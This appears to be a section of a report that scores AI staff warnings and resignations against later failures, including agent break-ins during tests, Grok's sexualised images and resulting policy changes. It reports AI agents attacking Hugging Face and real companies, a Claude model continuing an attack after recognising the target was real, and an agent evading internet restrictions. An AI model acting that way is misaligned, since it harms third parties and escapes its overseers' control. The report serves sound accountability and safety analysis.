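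Monitoring the agents' reasoning would probably have revealed the misbehaviour before it reached Hugging Face. Whether that would have stopped the attack depends on whether managers would have halted the tests and kept them halted until they understood what the agents were doing. The employees seem to have been right about the monitoring, but nothing published so far shows that they foresaw the attack.

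### The exits of Achiam and Heidecke

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, announced that they were leaving in July 2026. The attack became public the same month, so their exits can look like a warning.

Achiam's exit probably dates to 7 July and Heidecke's to 10 July, the day before agents broke into Hugging Face, though the exact dates are a little uncertain. AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), summarising a Wired report, says Achiam told colleagues on a Tuesday. Wired reported Heidecke's exit on a Friday, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, and Gizmodo puts the two exits four days apart. Fortune (2026) says Heidecke's exit followed another executive's in early July and came a few weeks before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack.

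Achiam had spent nearly nine years at OpenAI. He gave no single reason for leaving, and AInauten, another outlet summarizing Wired's reporting, adds that he did not link the decision to any specific incident. He planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major companies. He may have had private doubts about OpenAI, but none of these accounts reports that he objected to its testing.

Heidecke left as OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. The research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. He said this would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. Critics of such mergers argue that safety staff who report to a research leader have less power to delay a product. Heidecke may have shared that view, but the reports of his exit don't quote any objection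 from him.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, also left in July. None of the three departures counts as a warning, because none of the three people is known to have said anything that would have helped a regulator or director find the problem.

It is reasonable to ask whether Heidecke's departure contributed to the attack, because his job included overseeing tests for dangerous abilities. The agents began misbehaving in the spring, responders let the suspicious test continue on 27 June, and OpenAI restarted testing on 7 July, all probably before his exit became public. The reorganisation might have distracted people during the following ten days, when nobody noticed the attack, but OpenAI's technical report does not suggest this and no other evidence has emerged.

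Nothing published connects either man's decision to leave with the serious compromise that OpenAI's responders dealt with on 5 July. The timing might not be a coincidence, since the compromise came only days before the likely dates of both announcements and a senior safety manager could have heard about it. But senior people usually plan their exits well ahead.

### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for more than three years and led its work on safety transparency. He explained his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic at the start of October 2026. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He argued that this method no longer works now that AI is so capable, and that the company was not taking enough care as it rushed from one launch to the next. He wanted AI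 companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarises the former employee's main complaint as OpenAI's habit of fixing problems only after they appear. He cited as examples the attack on Hugging Face and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He also wrote that he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible.

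OpenAI's technical report gives his diagnosis some support. In early July the company found one flaw, repaired it and restarted the tests, and the agents soon found another. OpenAI extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to research tests only after the attack. It says many of the improvements it has since made to training were already in development. It also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

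Almost three months after the attack, Robinson argued that OpenAI's approach had been reactive, which was much easier to see by then than it would have been in June. A memo dated before July that made the same argument could count as a warning, but no such memo is public.

The essay could still count as a warning about the future. Tom's Hardware reports that he worried swarms of agents might act without anyone's permission, even if people never completely lost control of AI. About 700 agents had already done roughly that at OpenAI by then, so another such incident there within a year would be weak evidence of his foresight. His claim that the company lacks layers of backup is a better test, because investigators can check after the next failure whether a single mistake was enough to cause it.

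## Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's record contains so many objections that almost any failure there follows one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build similar systems but have had fewer public disputes over safety, so they offer a comparison. Following up on their employees' objections shows which ones preceded failures and which were false alarms. Looking for earlier warnings of each failure also identifies the failures that no one warned about, which a list of critics would leave out.

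### Sharma's letter and Anthropic's weaker promise

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic on 9 February 2026 and posted a long letter to his colleagues on X. He had led the company's Safeguards Research Team since it was created in early 2025. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* lists his work there on sycophancy, on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and on one of the first AI "safety cases" (written arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

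As Anthropic's safeguards lead, Sharma probably knew about specific weaknesses, but his letter names no model, fault or harm. He wrote that "the world is in peril", and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* quotes him blaming "a whole series of interconnected crises" as well as AI and bioweapons. He also wrote that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. These claims are too general for later events to show whether he was right.

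Fifteen days later, Anthropic weakened its best-known safety commitment. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

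Supporters of the change can argue that a company that stops alone may let less careful competitors take the lead. But competition also tempts companies to cut corners, and the new promise lapses when competitors are close.

Sharma may have had the rewrite in mind. Companies don't usually redraft such a policy in two weeks, and as a safeguards team leader, he could have seen a draft, but nobody has shown that he did. In any case, a policy change doesn't count as a safety failure.

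### The break-ins at Anthropic

In April 2026, about two months after Sharma left, Anthropic's Claude models began breaking into real organisations during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

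In four test runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that in every run it eventually recognised the system was real, but it continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository programmers use to install Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

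Anthropic didn't notice any of this for about three months. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found the six in which Claude had broken into real systems. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that two of the three victims didn't know about the break-ins until Anthropic contacted them, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The incidents belong in the middle of the severity scale.

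No Anthropic employee is known to have warned about the security of the company's test environments before the disclosure. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July review. The break-ins therefore count as a miss, though this is provisional because nobody has published a search of Anthropic's internal messages.

Sharma's departure is unlikely to have contributed. His team researched ways to stop people misusing Claude, but Anthropic had left the usual protections against misuse out of these tests to measure what the models could do.

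Anthropic's managers were already worried about security. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* reports that from early April the company moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy work, at the expense of research. The open connection still went unnoticed until late July. An employee who had warned in March that Anthropic needed to take security more seriously would have been urging a change the company was about to make, and that change might not have prevented the break-ins.

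Anthropic's formal tests didn't reveal the problem either. In a September follow-up, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company has since added a deliberately misconfigured exercise that a model can't solve without leaving the permitted systems.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed over the summer, so a warning's score can depend on the date of the official account used to judge it. In July, the company thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, it blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was "motivated reasoning". Suppose an employee had warned in March that Claude would talk itself into ignoring signs that a target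 was real. Someone using the July account might have given the warning only partial credit, while the August account would have fully supported the employee's diagnosis.

No known warning preceded two other failures involving Claude. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model had internet access on purpose, so even a warning about misconfigured test environments would not have covered the cause.

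Anthropic responded to its incidents by pausing external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, as well as some AI training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Jacob Coxon's widely publicised resignation came in September, too late to count as a warning of any of these incidents.

### Google and the "stochastic parrots" paper

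Google's staff have a longer history of public dissent, including a 2018 protest against Project Maven, a military AI contract. The company's most famous dispute over the risks of language models began in 2020, when managers told Timnit Gebru to withdraw *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, had written the paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others. Gebru set conditions for staying, and in December Google ended her employment. She says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation.

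Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work, including research on making models more efficient and less biased. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company. She had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

The paper argued that ever larger language models would use a great deal of energy and reproduce the prejudices in the web pages that developers trained them on. It also warned that the training data would become too large to document properly. Its best-known argument was that a model, like a parrot, strings words together without reference to their meaning, but does so fluently enough that readers would treat the result as informed.

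The energy argument has a mixed record. The paper repeated a widely quoted estimate of training emissions that Google researchers later calculated was 88 times too high for a company as energy-efficient as Google. But Google's total emissions rose 48% between 2019 and 2023, which the company attributed mainly to data centres and suppliers. It didn't say how much was due to language models, and emissions are not a safety failure as defined here.

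Readers have certainly treated false but fluent text as informed, but not within the default period of twelve months after the dispute. No failure clearly caused by one of Google's large language models became public in that time, because Google hadn't yet released a chatbot based on one. The paper's warning therefore counts as a false alarm after twelve months and as a hit after four years. The longer period seems fairer, since the paper was about where the technology was heading. But if Gebru and Mitchell get four years, every other critic should too, and many more warnings and failures will then match.

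### Bard's reviewers

Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared. The New York Times reported the next month that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch because Bard produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to Bloomberg, an employee had called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message in February and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people saw the message. One tester complained that Bard's instructions for landing a plane would lead to a crash, and another said its scuba-diving advice could kill someone.

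Jen Gennai, who oversaw the reviews, overruled the reviewers' recommendation. She said she had added to their list of risks and passed the list to senior leaders, who decided to launch Bard as a limited experiment. Google labelled it an experiment.

The reviewers were right that Bard would make things up. In November 2023 a group of Australian academics apologised for making false allegations against large accounting firms in a submission to a parliamentary inquiry. One of the academics had obtained the allegations from Bard. The warning counts as a hit because it matches both the chatbot and the weakness, and its lead time was about eight months.

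This correct prediction is weak evidence of the reviewers' foresight. They had already seen Bard invent things, as every chatbot did at the time, so the same objection would have been right about any chatbot launched in 2023. Their more alarming warning, that Bard's advice on flying or diving could lead to injury, counts as a false alarm because no known injury followed within the twelve months. People may have ignored the advice, or Google may have fixed it before anyone relied on it.

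In May 2024, Google added AI-written summaries to its search results. Soon afterward, one summary recommended putting glue on pizza and another recommended eating rocks. The summaries don't count as a match for the objections to Bard, although some people connect the two. They were a different product and appeared about 14 months after the reviewers objected.

### Departures from Google's AI laboratories

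Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He said that Google had acted very responsibly, so by his own account his departure was not a sign of trouble at the company.

In May 2026, during a test that involved Irregular, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies. No Google employee is known to have objected to how such tests were secured, so known disagreements did not predict this failure either.

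Bilal Chughtai, who worked on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, announced his resignation on 14 September 2026. Life.ru's *Эксперт по безопасности ИИ ушёл из Google DeepMind из-за страха за человечество* (2026), the only report to date his departure, says he left in July. Either date would put his departure after the Gemini test. Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post* reports that he feared companies might build superintelligent systems within a few years, lose control of them, and cause the "permanent disempowerment or death of humanity". His evidence of agents escaping control came from OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and he described no weakness at Google.

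A colleague, Josh Engels, announced on 12 September that he had left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team about three weeks earlier. He had joined METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'* (2026) reports that he had enjoyed his work at Google and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but was worried about AI systems that could help build more capable versions of themselves. Both men warned about the industry as a whole, and it is too early to judge either warning.

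### Meta's romantic chatbots

Meta's AI companions are chatbots with invented or celebrity personalities. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that staff in several departments had worried about letting these chatbots take part in sexual role-play, including with teenagers. The newspaper held hundreds of test conversations over several months and found that the chatbots would engage in sexual role-play even with users who said they were under 18. Meta called the tests manufactured and said sexual content made up a tiny share of what its chatbots sent to teenagers. It nonetheless made such conversations harder for minors to start.

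In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages were a mistake, and removed them.

New Mexico's attorney general filed internal Meta messages in a lawsuit against the company. Citing them, Reuters reported in January 2026 that Meta's head of child-safety policy had objected two years earlier to romantic companions that posed as minors, and that safety staff had also warned that companions open to teenagers could become sexual. Meta says the state chose the messages selectively, and that they show its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, directing that younger users not have access to explicit companions.

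The safety staff named both the product and the harm, so their warning counts as a provisional hit. The timing is less certain because the Journal ran its tests roughly a year after the January 2024 messages, at the edge of the twelve-month period, although the same conversations had probably been possible for some time before the tests.

Predicting this failure also took no unusual foresight, because the company's written rules allowed the chatbot to flirt with children. The staff were objecting to a decision, and the important question is why managers accepted the risk. A director would learn more from the record of that decision than from counting the objections.

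Meta also had a failure in 2026 with no known warning. Its models got into real systems during a cybersecurity test that involved Irregular.

### xAI's departures and the Grok images

The most harmful failure at any of the four companies involved Grok, xAI's chatbot, and it belongs at the top of the severity scale. In late December 2025, users of X, the social network xAI owned, discovered that they could tag Grok under a photograph and tell it to undress the person shown. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. One image showed two girls who looked between 12 and 16. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) dates it to 28 December.

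In early December, two to four weeks before the surge, three senior people announced that they were leaving xAI (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*). They were Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led a team working on the safety of Grok's training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on its personality and behaviour (Gold, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*).

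The three people left just before the scandal, as critics say, but neither article quotes an objection from any of them, so their departures don't count as warnings.

Their departures can't have started the problem either. A worker who labelled Grok's images told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to undress people had been common since spring 2025, and estimated that Grok obeyed about 90% of them. In December, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account use them. That change explains the sudden increase better than the departures do.

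The departures may still have slowed the response. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people, so losing even one experienced person would matter. However, the team focused on dangers such as cyberweapons, and nobody has identified a check on images that lapsed when Stark, Mu or Chen left.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, may have contributed to both the departures and the images. A source told Gold that Musk complained about restrictions on Grok's image generator at a meeting around the time of the three announcements. A chief executive who wants fewer restrictions may drive away safety staff and also get a less restricted product.

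Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, two people told Siddiqui and colleagues. The reporters also found that those teams had trouble working out whom to contact at xAI.

Their recollections came after the scandal, but part of the warning was published before it. In November 2025, The Information's *The Twins Pushing Elon Musk’s Plans to Replace X Staff With Grok* reported that X had just laid off half of the engineering team responsible for fighting illegal content, spam and influence campaigns. The team had already shrunk from more than 100 people to fewer than 20. According to Gold, The Information also reported, apparently in the same month, that X's staff feared Grok's image tool "could lead to the spread of illegal or otherwise harmful images".

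This counts as a successful prediction, made a month or two ahead. It is better evidence than most because reporters published the warning before the surge, so hindsight can't have shaped it. However, Grok had been undressing people in images for months by then, and the staff were probably describing a current problem that was about to get much bigger. Managers could have acted on the warning by testing the tool before making it available to everyone on X.

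Musk said in January that he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok, that Grok would refuse illegal requests, and that the company fixed any flaw that hackers found. xAI limited image generation to paying users and later blocked some requests in places where such images are illegal. Gold received only the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies" to her questions.

### Xai's other critics

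Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says in a lawsuit that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors about Grok's safety. According to The Star's *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety* (2026), he alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a safety presentation he was due to give its leaders. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) describes warnings that Grok could spread discrimination or information related to weapons. Those harms are different from the images, so the warnings don't show that he foresaw them.

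Kim's complaints might match an earlier failure. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X, for which xAI apologised. Kim predicted this failure only if he warned about discrimination before the posts appeared. His lawsuit dates from June 2026, so the timing of his warning can't be established without a dated message. For now, the July posts count as a failure with no documented earlier warning.

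Many more people criticised xAI after the image scandal. By 11 February 2026, six of its 12 founders had left, five of them in the previous year (Fortune, *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company*, 2026). They included Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes a former employee as saying there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Such accounts may help explain what went wrong, but they came too late to predict it.

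### Three companies and one evaluator

The test incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta all involved Irregular, so they may not be three independent failures. If one mistake in how Irregular and its clients set up tests caused all three, a single warning about it would have counted as three correct predictions. There was no such warning, so the incidents count as three missed predictions, although the companies may have overlooked only one thing.

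Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If *n* incidents have a correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Three incidents count as three if they are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), as one and a half if *ρ* is 0.5, and as one if they have an identical cause (*ρ* = 1). Nobody has published enough about the incidents at Google and Meta to estimate the correlation, so a careful researcher would do the calculation with *ρ* at 0 and again at 1.

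Irregular's involvement doesn't prove that it was at fault. It tests models for several leading companies, so it would often be involved in incidents even if its environments were no worse than anyone else's. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that it and Irregular had misunderstood each other. Anthropic also said it was fixing the problems as if the responsibility were its own. Anthropic could have checked the connection before the tests or watched the logs during them.

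The arrangement also means that a list of objections by AI companies' staff would omit any warnings from Irregular's engineers. They work for none of those companies, but they may have been the people best placed to notice that a supposedly sealed environment was open. A regulator asking about test security should question the contractors too.

Public dissent would have been a poor guide to which companies needed that inspection. OpenAI's staff complained publicly far more than staff at Anthropic, Google or Meta, yet models from all four companies got into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. The attack on Hugging Face was the most elaborate of these incidents, so dissent might help predict how serious a failure will be, but a single attack can't establish that.

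### The scores

All three hits concern chatbots or image tools whose faults staff could see in ordinary use. No known warning preceded any of the break-ins by AI agents at these companies. This may be because few employees examine test environments closely, or because people who object to those environments have more reason to keep quiet about security flaws.

| Company | Warning or failure | What is known | Score |
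|---|---|---|---|
| Google | *Stochastic Parrots* paper, 2020 | No clear match in a year; chatbot errors from 2023 | False alarm at twelve months, hit at four years |
| Google | Bard makes false statements, early 2023 | False allegations reached an Australian inquiry that November | Hit |
| Google | Bard's advice could injure people, early 2023 | No known injury | False alarm |
| Meta | Companions could become sexual with minors, from January 2024 | Tests in early 2025 found that they did | Hit (provisional) |
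| xAI | Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | No earlier warning with a confirmed date | Miss |
| xAI | Devin Kim's complaints, by September 2025 | Dates unknown; no match with the image scandal | Undecidable |
| Anthropic | Hackers' use of Claude, reported November 2025 | No known warning | Miss |
| xAI | Grok could spread illegal images, November 2025 | Mass production of sexualised images from late December | Hit |
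| Anthropic | Mrinank Sharma's letter, February 2026 | Named no system, weakness or harm | Undecidable |
| Anthropic | Break-ins during tests, from April 2026 | No known warning; involved Irregular | Miss |
| Google | Gemini enters three companies, May 2026 | No known warning; involved Irregular | Miss |
| Meta | Break-in during a test, 2026 | No known warning; involved Irregular | Miss |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 in a UK government test, reported August 2026 | No known warning | Miss |
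| Google | Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, September 2026 | General warnings about future AI | Undecidable |

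## Policy changes that followed departures and protest

Staff who object to a product or a contract may change what their company does, whether or not they are right about the danger. Their influence is hard to prove, because AI companies revise their policies often and also respond to investors, courts and competitors. An objection is more likely to have contributed to a change when staff had asked for that change, the company wasn't already planning it, and someone involved in the decision names the protest as a reason.

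### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began supplying software for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Most staff learned of the contract in early 2018, and by April more than 3,000 had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They asked him to cancel the contract and publish a policy stating that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

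On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. Gizmodo reported that she called the backlash terrible for the company. Six days later Pichai published a set of AI Principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violates international norms. This is good evidence that dissent changed policy, because the demand came first, the change largely matched it, and the manager responsible mentioned the protest.

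The staff didn't get everything they wanted. Google finished the contract, Pichai said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. But the principles did affect later decisions. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would comply with them. (It also lacked some of the necessary government certifications.)

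Google removed its weapons pledge on 4 February 2025, after six years and eight months. That day, two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should support national security. Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel's government that it shares with Amazon, and it kept the contract. Managers had told staff that Maven was worth only about $9 million, although leaked emails showed that they expected it to grow. The protesters of 2018 may have won partly because meeting their demand cost Google little money.

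### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, eleven days after Jan Leike publicly criticised the company's priorities. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had already replied to Leike in a note saying that it would be fine if safety requirements delayed releases (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*). The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes. Altman was a member, so he was helping to oversee his own management.

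That September, OpenAI turned it into an independent board committee without Altman. According to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, the committee could now delay a model's release until the model met certain safety criteria.

The dates suggest that the departures influenced the board, but no director has publicly said so. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left, so Leike's effect can't be separated from the others'. OpenAI was also being criticized for its exit agreements. It announced the committee when it announced that it had begun training its next major model, which would have been a natural time to review its processes anyway.

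Leike had asked for more safety work rather than a committee, and OpenAI closed his team the same month. That autumn, OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, where Rosie Campbell had worked with Miles Brundage. Campbell cited that team's closure and Brundage's exit as reasons for her resignation, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*.

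The committee kept its authority when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined that year to say whether it had ever held back a model, citing the confidentiality of its work. Power over releases also leaves a large gap where models are not meant for release. The model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so even a strict committee could have approved every product correctly without having occasion to consider it.

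### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and the training pauses

In July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The National puts the number at more than 1,100 and Nolan at more than 1,300, probably because people kept signing. They asked the U.S. government to support a mechanism to help "deliberately pace" AI development. They argued that society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone.

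The Google staff who opposed Maven had confronted their managers, but some of the most senior people in the industry signed this letter themselves. insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* lists Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, two of Anthropic's founders, among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Treating later steps by those companies as concessions to the signatories is misleading, since some of the people taking those steps had signed.

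The government didn't create the mechanism. In late September, President Trump unveiled a voluntary safety accord signed by executives of six companies. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the accord was a sign that the government would not regulate AI for now.

Nolan attributes the pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to the concern that led to the letter. OpenAI's incidents explain the timing better. On 18 August, OpenAI said that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and that its largest planned training run was on hold. On 28 August, it began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra.

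In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause, saying it would stop all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Press Trust of India traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got around internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed U.S. government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to its own systems' behavior. It also paused alone and set its own conditions for restarting, while the letter's signatories had wanted a way for companies to slow down together.

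### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then, in 2026, at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He announced his resignation on X late on 8 September (9 September in Europe).

Coxon wrote that both companies were racing to build AI that could improve itself and exceed human abilities, and that the people building it believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said many executives and senior researchers toned this down for the press but admitted their fears in private, according to the text in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but were racing because they trusted nobody else to be responsible. insider.gr reports that he considered Anthropic's efforts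 sincere but believed no company could build such AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

Two senior colleagues supported Coxon's account of the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said that Anthropic was doing its best, so he did not fully share Coxon's judgment of the company. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

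On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that AI companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He also promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman said that day that OpenAI would do the same.

The four-day gap suggests that Coxon prompted the essay. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after his post, and that the chief executives' own statements increased it further. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Its managers had good reason to answer a resignation that accused them of recklessness, especially after two of their own research leaders had endorsed much of it.

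But Amodei had supported most of these ideas before Coxon left. In June he proposed mandatory outside testing and giving the government power to block dangerous models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that Anthropic's accompanying framework would have required large developers to hire an independent evaluator. Amodei also signed the July letter. On 7 September, the day before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily.

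Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had also already sent one researcher each to work inside OpenAI for a pilot review between 21 July and 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. On 18 September, ten days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic announced an evaluation partnership with the consulting company Accenture, in which each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Companies seldom negotiate a deal that large in ten days, so the talks probably began before he resigned.

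Coxon most likely affected when Amodei spoke and how many people listened. The attack on Hugging Face seems a more important cause of both the resignation and the essay. KJZZ reports that the attack contributed to Coxon's decision to leave, and Coxon thought it had made agreements between American companies more feasible. A draft of Amodei's essay dated August would nearly settle the matter, but none is public.

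On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better from theft and improve its alignment. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he ruled out a safety incident as the reason, and that more than 100 technical staff would join the dozens who had already moved to safety and security work. He also proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, though Anthropic itself planned to try a wait of only 14 days.

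Coxon had wanted governments or the whole industry to act, and one company's six-week delay falls well short of that. Amodei still opposes a complete pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him calling such a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

### What happened to the embedded evaluators

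Evaluators who work inside a company can see far more than outsiders who test a finished model. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that these embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could watch a model develop during training, talk to staff, and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled what they should see, how they should report it, or who should pay them.

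More than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the same day as Anthropic's announcement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Accenture would not meet that condition, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, though it says the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own money.

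OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table shows the main terms, as described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Evaluator | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
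| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a wider review of monitoring is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | Examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. thezvi notes that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers dismissed around 1 October, says that in his last week he watched outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

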